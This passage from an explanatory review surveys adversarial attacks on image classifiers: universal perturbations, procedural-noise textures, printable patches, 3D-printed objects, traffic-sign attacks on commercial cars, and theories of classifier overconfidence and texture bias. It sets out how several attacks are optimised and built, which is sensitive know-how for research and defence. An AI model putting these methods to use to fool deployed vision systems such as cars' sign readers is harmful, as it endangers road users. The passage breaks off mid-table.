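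Many of the patterns also worked on networks they weren't made for. The one made for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels given by the other five networks, while the one made for GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% to 46.2%. Using the photographs in a different order produced a different pattern for the same network, and the two patterns had almost no pixel-by-pixel correlation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on photographs with universal perturbations added, a newly made pattern still changed 76.2% of the network's labels.

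Classifiers mostly assigned the altered photographs to a few dominant classes, even though the attackers had not chosen a target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these classes occupy large regions of image space, an idea close to the third of the three views.

Universal perturbations also work on CLIP. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made them using a collection of up to 64 CLIP image networks. At each step, their algorithm favours the networks that the current pattern fools least, but also selects rarely used ones. With pixel changes capped at 12/255, a single pattern misled CLIP networks outside the collection and disrupted the captions and answers of multimodal models that use CLIP to process images. Patterns transferred better as the collection grew from 16 networks to 64.

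### Textures from computer graphics

Universal perturbations tend to look like wavy or striped textures. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that they resemble procedural noise, which film and game artists use to draw natural-looking surfaces. A short formula generates this noise without a neural network. Co and colleagues tested whether the noise would also change a classifier's labels.

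Their main example was Perlin noise. The program lays a grid over the image and gives each grid point a slope in a random direction. The value at each pixel is a smooth blend of the slopes at the four surrounding grid points, which produces soft, cloudy shapes. Adding finer copies of the noise gives more detail. Co and colleagues then turned the clouds into bands with

brightness = sin(2π × φ × noise value)

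If the noise value rises gradually from 0 to 1 across part of the image and φ is 5, the brightness there goes through five cycles, making five light and five dark bands.

They also tried Gabor noise, which scatters many copies of a small striped spot over the image. For vertical stripes, the spot's formula is exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) × cos(2πx/λ), where σ controls the spot's size and λ is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe. The CPPN fooling images also combine Gaussians with waves, so these textures are the closest link between faint noise on photographs and abstract patterns that classifiers label as objects.

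Co and colleagues added 1,000 random textures of each type to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a cap of 16/255. Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. Plain random noise of the same strength typically raised its error rate to 27.0%. The median Gabor texture raised it to 49.1% and the median Perlin texture to 57.7%, although nobody had adjusted either to the network. One of the strongest Perlin textures worked on all five networks in the study:

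| Network | Errors on unaltered photographs | Errors with the same Perlin texture added |
|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with adversarial training | 20.1% | 45.9% |

An attacker who can query the network does even better. Each type of texture has only four settings, and an automatic search over them needed fewer than ten queries on average per successful attack.

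Sometimes the new label describes the texture. A photograph of a tabby cat was labeled "shower curtain", and Perlin textures often led to "brain coral" or "maze". With one Gabor texture, 37.8% of the photographs that fooled the classifier were labeled "window screen". But this was unusual. For about 80% of the Perlin textures, the most common wrong label applied to at most a tenth of the photographs. The texture usually disrupts the evidence for the real object without adding strong evidence for one particular class.

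Co and colleagues concluded that the textures act on low-level features, such as edges and stripes, which a network's early layers detect regardless of the image's class. The evidence is mainly that filters in those layers often look like Gabor spots, and the researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the effect disappeared. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) found that other types of procedural noise also act as universal perturbations.

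### A sticker for any scene

An adversarial patch may change its pixels as much as the attacker likes, but only within a small area. The limit is therefore the patch's area, and proofs against patches have to assume such a limit. To make a patch p that turns any scene into a toaster, Brown and colleagues looked for the p that maximises

average of ln(confidence in "toaster" for the photograph with p pasted in)

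where the average runs over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. At each step, the program pastes the current patch into a batch of photographs in different ways, computes the gradient for the patch's own pixels and adjusts them.

Using the logarithm favours patches that work everywhere over patches that work very well in only a few places. Suppose one patch produces 90% confidence in "toaster" on a table and 1% on a lawn, while another produces 30% on both. The first has the higher plain average, at 45.5% against 30%, but the second has the higher average logarithm, at −1.20 against −2.36, so the search selects the second.

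Brown and colleagues trained patches on up to five ImageNet networks together. They also tested a black-box attack by training a patch on four of the networks and trying it on the fifth. For comparison, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the patches at making the networks classify an image as a toaster. A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign kept much of its effect.

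The printed patch made VGG16, one of the networks used to create it, classify a banana on a table as a toaster. The patch was less reliable under other conditions. The researchers advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright, and it fooled an unrelated phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Later work measured how much size and position matter. Patches in *LaVAN* (2018) covered 2% of the image, without touching the main object, and made the classifier give whichever label the attacker chose. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, counted any change from a correct label as a success. A patch designed to look like "plate" to a classifier, placed at random positions, succeeded against ResNet-50 on 39% of photographs when it covered 5% of the image and on 19% when it covered 1.25%. Against a ResNet-50 with adversarial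 training, the figures were 36% and 11%.

Choosing the position helps the attacker a great deal. Kimhi and colleagues tried many positions for each photograph. At the best position, the larger patch succeeded on 84% of photographs, and a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, succeeded on 69%. But the most vulnerable positions were often on the object itself, so some of these successes probably came from covering an important part of it. The patches in *LaVAN* and the sticker beside the banana are better evidence that a pattern can make a classifier misidentify an object in full view.

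Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how ImageNet is labeled. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so they argue that the network learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. *LaVAN* complicates this explanation by reporting that the gradient for restoring the correct label was often no larger at the patch than elsewhere in the image. However, this gradient measures the effect of a further small change to the image, not how much the patch already contributes to the label, so the result and the explanation may be compatible.

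Vision transformers are also vulnerable. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches developed on convolutional networks made transformers miss people in photographs. The success rate ranged from 40% to over 99% across transformers and appeared to depend on the data and methods used in each model's early training.

### Printed photographs and 3D objects

Printing can damage a faint perturbation more easily than a patch. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped out the pictures. When each pixel value could change by at most 16, the single-step attack worked about as well after printing. Inception v3 labelled 36.3% of the original files correctly and 36.4% of the photographed prints. A second attack, which took repeated small steps towards the lowest-ranked class, cut accuracy to 1.0% on the original files but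 only to 60.0% on the photographed prints. The printer and camera largely destroyed its finer pattern.

Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by including the distortions in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, is the one that Brown and colleagues adapted for patches. It maximises

average of ln(confidence in the target class) − λ × average visible change

over many random views of the object. A larger λ keeps the object closer to its normal appearance.

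For a 3D object, the attacker changes only the surface colours. A program renders each view of the object with a random camera distance, angle, background and lighting. In a given view, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the program can calculate how each colour affects the classifier's output. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of their 3D printer. Fooling the classifier over a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change.

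In simulation, 200 coloured objects received their target labels in 83.4% of views on average. The researchers then printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a "rifle" in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in two. It classified the baseball as an "espresso" in 59, as another wrong object in 31 and as a baseball in ten. The network had recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time.

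Later work made even faint perturbations survive printing. In a small test of six images in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary single-step and projected gradient attacks failed after printing. Attacks that accounted for the printed and photographed result reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero in many cases, with perturbations capped at 2 to 16.

### Road signs and commercial cars

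The turtle and the toaster sticker fooled networks that the attackers could study in full. Carmakers keep their sign-reading systems secret, so an attacker has to develop the pattern on a different network and rely on it also fooling the car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs under real driving conditions.

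The most informative test is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, where Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. They chose three published attacks that had already transferred between research systems, including one based on the method behind the 2017 stop-sign stickers. They made a version of each attack with each of two object detectors, which are networks that locate and label objects in an image. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed-limit signs, giving 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

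The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In each of the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car on all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the inventors' own tests of whether the attacks transferred to other detectors. Poor reproduction probably does not explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks matched or nearly matched their published success rates on the detectors used to make them.

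Wang and colleagues found a possible explanation in how the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because the car needs to detect one only once. A fake sign with an independent 10% chance of being detected at each of ten moments would register 65% of the time.

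By this stricter measure, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the network. But memory cannot explain all the failures on the road, because all six attacks failed on one car that did not keep the stop sign in memory after it disappeared. The car that missed the sign in the two successful combinations did have a memory. The patterns probably also transferred poorly to the cars' networks. The tests covered only hidden signs, in bright sun at 5 mph, so the low success rate may not apply to fake signs.

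Attackers can use light instead of a printed pattern. A survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Another attack, GhostStripe, uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes across the sign. Reflective patches can be inconspicuous by day and mislead a sign-recognition system only when headlights hit them at night.

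Gupta and Passerone judge that such attacks can require only low to medium capability, because the attacker needs a line of sight to the camera but no access to the car's computer. They add that cheap materials make the attacks easy to repeat elsewhere. The survey collects other groups' experiments and includes no new road tests, so it remains unclear whether light would fool commercial cars more often than printed patterns did. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which repeated patterns, such as black and white stripes, make systems with paired cameras misjudge an obstacle's distance rather than its identity.

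## First view: classifiers are overconfident on images unlike their training data

Nguyen and colleagues thought their fooling images most likely worked because a classifier learns to separate classes without learning how far the images of each class extend. Training rewards a network for putting photographs of lions on one side of a boundary and photographs of toasters on the other. The boundary continues far beyond those photographs, into parts of image space that contain almost nothing but noise, and every image there still falls on one side or the other. An image can lie deep inside the lions' side without resembling a lion, and because confidence usually rises with distance from the boundary, the network may label it a lion with near certainty.

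### Telling classes apart and knowing what they look like

In the language of probability, AlexNet is a discriminative model. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative model estimates p(x, y), the probability that the image and the label occur together, which equals

p(x, y) = p(y|x) × p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the image itself, whatever its label. Static should have a very low p(x) in a model of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a system with access to p(x) could discount its confidence in a label whenever p(x) is low.

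Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by a single measurement, x. Cats average −1 and dogs average 1, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and both are equally common. The correct probability of "dog" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which is 88% at x = 1 and 99.9999998% at x = 10. The second figure is right if the animal must be a cat or a dog. But the bell curve for dogs is only about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as high at x = 10 as at its centre, so the animal is almost certainly neither. A discriminative model outputs only the probability of "dog", which doesn't show how unusual the measurement is.

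A generative model helps only if the system uses p(x) itself. If the system only compares how probable the measurement is for cats and for dogs, it gets the same 99.9999998% confidence.

Generative models in 2014 could not handle images as large as ImageNet's, so Nguyen and colleagues left their suggestion untested. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model on MNIST, and it misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of digits with small perturbations. They concluded that a model does not resist adversarial images just because it is generative, though some other kind of generative training might provide that resistance. But they measured only how often the model mislabeled digits, not whether it assigned the altered ones a low probability.

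Generative classifiers have since improved. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that they outperform discriminative ones on realistic tests with unfamiliar kinds of image, but still take too much computation to be practical. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that classifiers built from diffusion models, a common type of image generator, have some resistance to adversarial images, but that the leading robust classifiers still rely on adversarial training. Estimating p(x) is also difficult. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that some models of p(x) rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

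### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a more specific reason for the overconfidence, which is that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an image has n values, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that helps, the score changes by

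ε × m × n

A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, the weights average 0.01 in size, and the attacker moves each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a classifier with two classes, where the score is the gap between them, this shift multiplies the odds of the wrong class by exp(5.9), or about 365. If the classifier was 99% confident in the right class, it is now about 79% confident in the wrong one.

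The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each value, most of the effects would cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.015, which changes the odds by about 1.5%. This is why a classifier can keep the same label for a photograph under heavy random noise but change it after a much fainter adversarial perturbation.

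Deep networks consist largely of linear parts, although they are not linear overall. The most common non-linear part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Designers favour such parts because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues added more and more of one adversarial perturbation to a handwritten 4 and plotted the network's scores for the ten digits. The scores followed nearly straight lines over long stretches, and the wrong labels stayed the same across a wide range of perturbation strengths. Adversarial images therefore fill broad regions rather than rare, isolated points.

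Linearity might also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If every network trained on a dataset resembles the same linear classifier, an image that fools one should push the others towards the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested them on two simpler classifiers, one of them linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The other classifier, which was much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

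Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that enlarging an image increases the classifier's score for the unaltered image as well as the shift a perturbation causes. Doubling an image's width and height gives it four times as many values, so a perturbation shifts the score four times as far, but the unaltered image's score is also about four times as large. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. The perturbations that fooled it on 99% of the digits looked equally strong at both sizes.

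They also designed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so the only efficient way to change its answer was to turn the black half white, which people would also see as a change of class.

The number of pixels therefore doesn't fully explain the problem. Tanay and Griffin proposed that a classifier's boundary can separate the training images well and still be tilted so that it passes very close to them. This can happen when the boundary depends on patterns that hardly vary in the training images, because tilting it along those patterns barely reduces accuracy. Their account still fits the first view, because the boundary can tilt only where there are no training images to constrain it.

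### Rubbish that classifiers label

Tanay and Griffin's objection concerns small perturbations of real images. Goodfellow and colleagues also applied the linearity argument to images that belong to no class, which they called rubbish-class inputs. A linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data, so an attacker can get a confident false label just by moving the image far enough.

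Other classifiers also failed on random noise, which the deep MNIST network had confidently labelled as digits. In the same test, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 failed on 93.4% of noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4% on its mistakes. A linear softmax classifier for MNIST failed on 59.8%, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier give random noise a chosen label by moving the noise one step along the gradient for that class. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They called the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet, and argued that the regular shapes in the images those searches produced came from the search method and were not needed to fool the network.

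The MNIST noise was an extreme test, however. Its values came from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lay outside the 0-to-1 range of real pixels, and no screen could display such an image.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a formal version of this idea in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs and the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50.

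The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU has only two modes. Take a score computed from one input x as

score = 2 × max(0, x) − 3 × max(0, x − 1)

The output of a small ReLU network with one input x might be 0 for negative x, rise with a slope of 2 until x = 1, and then fall with a slope of −1 for all larger x. Even if the training data end at x = 1.5, the slope is still −1 at x = 1,000. A full network has many ReLUs and many inputs, but each ReLU is either on or off, so there are finitely many combinations. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

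Now start from an all-zero input and travel outwards in a straight line, multiplying some image x by a growing number α. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so the journey cannot leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score of class k is

score of class k = α × bₖ + cₖ

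where bₖ and cₖ are fixed for that direction. The class with the largest bₖ pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit. Its confidence therefore tends to 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the region, and it excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest bₖ.

With two classes, a gap of 0.5 between their scores gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. Ten times further out, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, if the constants cₖ are negligible. With more classes, confidence still approaches 100%, but further out. If one class leads each of 999 others by 5, its confidence is 13%. At twice that distance, the lead is 10 and the confidence is 96%.

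Simple corrections to the output do not fix this overconfidence. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common way to make a classifier less confident, slows the growth of the gap between scores but does not stop it. Rejecting images that the classifier labels with low confidence also fails, because it labels these images with high confidence.

### A classifier that falls back to equal confidence

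Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. An RBF network scores an image by its closeness to stored examples. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, each training image adds an amount to a class's score in proportion to

exp(−γ × squared distance to that training image)

where γ controls how quickly the influence fades. Far from all the training images, every such term is close to zero. All the class scores are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of K classes a confidence of about 1/K.

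Hein and colleagues also proved how far is far enough. Every confidence is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

Here A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.16 is enough to put the probability of every class between 9% and 11%.

Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the benefit in practice. Their RBF network made no errors on the noise images. It mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. (It could go below 10% because it did not have to share 100% among the ten digits.)

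The same low confidence on unfamiliar images makes RBF networks poor at recognising objects, because an image of a lion in a new position can be far from every stored image of a lion. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep RBF networks, but every model that resisted perturbations also made many errors on its own training images. RBF networks show that classifiers need not be overconfident far from their training data, though the designs that have worked well are.

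### Real pixels have limits

The theorem relies on multiplying an input by a large number, but a pixel value cannot go above full brightness, so the result soon stops being an image. Hein and colleagues say that, for this reason, the theorem does not apply directly to images.

To test valid images, they started with random noise whose pixel values were valid and scaled it up until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The typical factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum, which made the result a valid image again. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of these images for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-10.

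Valid images can produce the same overconfidence, but the theorem does not explain why. Scaling uniform noise by a factor of 8.1 sends about 88% of its values to the maximum allowed, leaving a mostly white picture with scattered coloured or dark specks. That picture no longer lies on the straight line used in the proof.

The theorem also covers only some networks. *SPOOF* obtained its highest confidences on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which uses a smooth alternative to ReLU called GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the scores of a GELU network also grew without limit in both directions, although a single GELU levels off in one of them.

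Transformers also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence keeps its average output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In small experiments with real networks, outputs kept growing without the step but soon levelled off with it. Bounded scores can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 5 between their scores gives 99.3% confidence. Unlimited growth in scores is therefore only one cause of overconfidence, and ViT-B/16's overconfidence probably has another.

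### Unfamiliar images often get low confidence

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that classifiers usually become less confident as images become less like their training data, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not cause overconfidence. They tested networks on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise, blurring, and sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the outputs drifted towards the best guess a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a confidence equal to its share of the training examples, or 10% each for the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10.

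The reason seems to lie in the later layers. A layer's weights respond strongly to the patterns that training images produce, and unfamiliar images match those patterns less well. Their signal therefore shrinks as it passes through the network, and the output comes to depend mainly on constants added at each layer. Kang and colleagues found that these constants alone produce something close to the cautious guess.

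Adversarial images were an exception. When Kang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to MNIST digits, the signal was stronger than for ordinary digits, and the outputs moved further from the cautious guess. They suggest that the attack makes the image line up with the network's weights.

Simple synthetic images also tend to get low confidence. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested classifiers on artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, using a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of real ImageNet photographs. In the seven tests for which the paper gives examples, a vision transformer wrongly accepted at most 0.5% of the images. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, did equally well on the plain colours but accepted 60.5% of the images in another test.

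Hein and colleagues tested two networks on blurred noise with valid pixel values. The MNIST network's top confidence averaged 46.3% on the noise, compared with 99.1% on real digits. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise, averaging 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on photographs. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the image that produced the highest confidence, the average rose to 100% for both networks.

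Most strange images are not fooling images, but a search can find fooling images close to them. A vision transformer rejects a plain black picture, yet *SPOOF* fooled one by changing a small share of a black picture's pixels. The first view explains why training does nothing to prevent such images from existing, but not why they are so easy to find.

### Why this pattern gets this label

The view explains even less about which label a pattern will get. In the theorem, the predicted class is the one whose score rises fastest in a given direction, but the proof doesn't link that class to what the image contains. If chance during training determined the labels of images far from the data, separately trained networks should assign different labels to them.

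Different networks often give the same label to an image evolved to fool one of them. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved CPPN images to fool each one. On average, the other copy gave 64.4% of the images the same top label, although there were 1,000 labels to choose from. Agreement was lower between networks of different designs, but AlexNet still gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Agreement with very high confidence was rarer, as both copies of AlexNet gave at least 99% confidence to the same label for only 6.1% of the images.

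Nguyen and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the shared labels. A network needs only features that distinguish one class from the others, so an image with those features can receive the label without the rest of the object. But if they are right, the network is responding to something in the image that really is associated with the class.

### Adding uncertainty, and what the view predicts

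Defenders of the view can reply that the theorem describes only one way for the problem to arise, and that their diagnosis suggests a fix. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, even when other values also fit the data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced each value with a range of plausible ones. Near the training data, the plausible weights all give similar answers. Farther away, their answers differ more, so averaging them lowers the classifier's confidence.

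In the simplest case, a two-class score equals a single weight w multiplied by the distance α. If the plausible values of w have an average of μ and a standard deviation of s, the averaged prediction is approximately that of a classifier with the score

z = αμ / √(1 + (π/8) × s² × α²)

For large α, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so z approaches a fixed limit. With μ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 82% at α = 10, and it never exceeds about 83%. Without the uncertainty, the confidence at α = 10 would be 99.3%.

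Kristiadi and colleagues proved that treating even just the last layer's weights as uncertain limits a two-class classifier's confidence far from its training data, and their experiments suggested that this also helps with more classes. The limit can still be too high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers added a term that makes the uncertainty grow faster than the score, so that confidence far from the data falls to an even split between the classes.

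The treatment reduces overconfidence on images far from the training data, which supports the theorem's account of that problem. But the approximation in the first paper does not move the boundary between the classes, so a misclassified altered photograph stays misclassified, perhaps with less confidence. Lower confidence is the right response to a fooling image, but these proofs apply to images far from the data and do not cover attackers who search for a weak point nearby.

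Researchers can test the first view. If classifiers are easy to fool because they cannot tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, then a classifier that can tell them apart should give low confidence to abstract patterns, including new ones that an attacker designs against it. One way to build such a classifier is to train it to give low confidence to noise, which Hein and colleagues also tried. If attackers can always find new patterns that it classifies with high confidence, overconfidence on unfamiliar images cannot be the whole explanation.

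## Second view: the patterns contain real evidence for the class

On the second view, a classifier labels an abstract pattern "starfish" because the pattern contains a feature that occurs in photographs of starfish and rarely in others. People may not notice the feature, or may notice it but not accept it as enough to make a starfish. Training rewards a classifier only for giving the right label, so any feature that predicts the label helps, however odd it looks. This could explain why a particular pattern gets a particular label and why a second network often gives it the same one, which the first view leaves unexplained.

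### Class colours and repeated parts

Some of the evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, even though they preferred the first view. Their evolved "starfish" image combines the orange of the animal with the blue of water, and their "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. On MNIST, images classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search selected images only for high confidence, so these features appeared because they raised it. Separate runs often found different patterns for the same class, which suggests that each class has several cues.

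People notice these likenesses mainly after reading the label, so a stronger test is to alter the pattern and measure the effect. Many of the images made with CPPNs, small networks that draw regular shapes, repeat one element many times. The repetition could be a by-product of the drawing method, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. The classifier's confidence fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies had been adding evidence for the class. Extra pairs of ears might likewise add to the evidence for a fox, whereas a network that had learned a fox's overall structure should become less confident when an image shows several pairs on one animal.

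Separately trained networks often gave the patterns the same label, which also suggests that the patterns contain real evidence for the class. This agreement extended beyond AlexNet's ImageNet labels to MNIST, where two copies of one network gave the same label to 46.0% of the evolved images and were both at least 99% confident in the same digit for 27.3% of them. For the digits 2, 6 and 9, separate runs produced similar designs that fooled both copies.

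But when two copies of AlexNet agreed on a label, the copy that the image had evolved for was more confident 96.6% of the time. The images seem to mix patterns that any network would associate with the class and patterns that work on only one network.

### A classifier that sees only small pieces

The repeated ears make sense if a classifier adds up evidence from small parts of an image without checking how they fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can do nothing else. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its wider filters replaced by filters one pixel wide, so that each of its final features depends on a small square of the image. It scores each square separately for every class and then averages:

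score of a class = (evidence in square 1 + … + evidence in square N) / N

Suppose an image has 100 squares, a wheel gives 10 units of evidence for "bicycle", a piece of frame gives 1, and everything else gives 0. A photograph with two wheels and eight pieces of frame scores (20 + 8) / 100 = 0.28. An image containing only five loose wheels scores 0.5. Brendel and Bethge also use the example of five unconnected wheels, which a BagNet would score higher for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of one.

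With squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image, BagNet's top five guesses included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet test photographs. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. Most ImageNet photographs can therefore be classified from small pieces, however the pieces are arranged, and a network may not learn more than that if its training doesn't require it.

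Because BagNet scores each square separately, researchers can also see which squares decided the label. For the tench, a large fish, they were often squares showing fingers against a greenish background. Anglers hold the fish up for the camera, so fingers do predict "tench" in ImageNet, even though they are not part of the fish. BagNet similarly recognised book jackets by their lettering, and it confused them with T-shirts and websites with text on them.

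VGG-16, an ordinary network, behaved much like a BagNet in two of Brendel and Bethge's tests. When they scrambled photographs into textures that kept local features but destroyed the overall shapes, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When they covered several parts of a photograph more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect was roughly the sum of the effects of covering each part alone, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so they are less well described as adding up evidence from separate parts.

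### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested classifiers on images whose local texture and overall shape came from different classes. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. ResNet-50 labelled an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an Indian elephant, with 63.9% confidence.

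They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 77.9% of ResNet-50's matched the texture, as did 82.8% of VGG-16's and 57.1% of AlexNet's. For people, 95.9% matched the shape.

The preference for texture depended on the training images, and the same network design can learn to use shape instead. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that an object's texture no longer predicted its class. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares had the right class in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted images when it was trained on those. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22% when trained on the ordinary photographs.

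These results would explain much of why classifiers label abstract patterns as objects. An evolved image with stripes or a grid is nearly all texture, and if the classifier relies mostly on texture, the missing outline hardly matters.

### Doubts about the texture finding

Recent work disputes the size of the texture preference, and perhaps its existence. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object in the repainted images, which favours texture in any network that adds up evidence across the image. The textures also included colours and bits of outline. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of the background. Removing the texture there raised the shape scores of ordinary networks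 about as much as training on repainted images had seemed to.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the competition with a simpler test. They weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disturbed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the whole object but leaves many of its parts intact. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. They weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the edges. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a share of the network's accuracy on the original images.

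| Network | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
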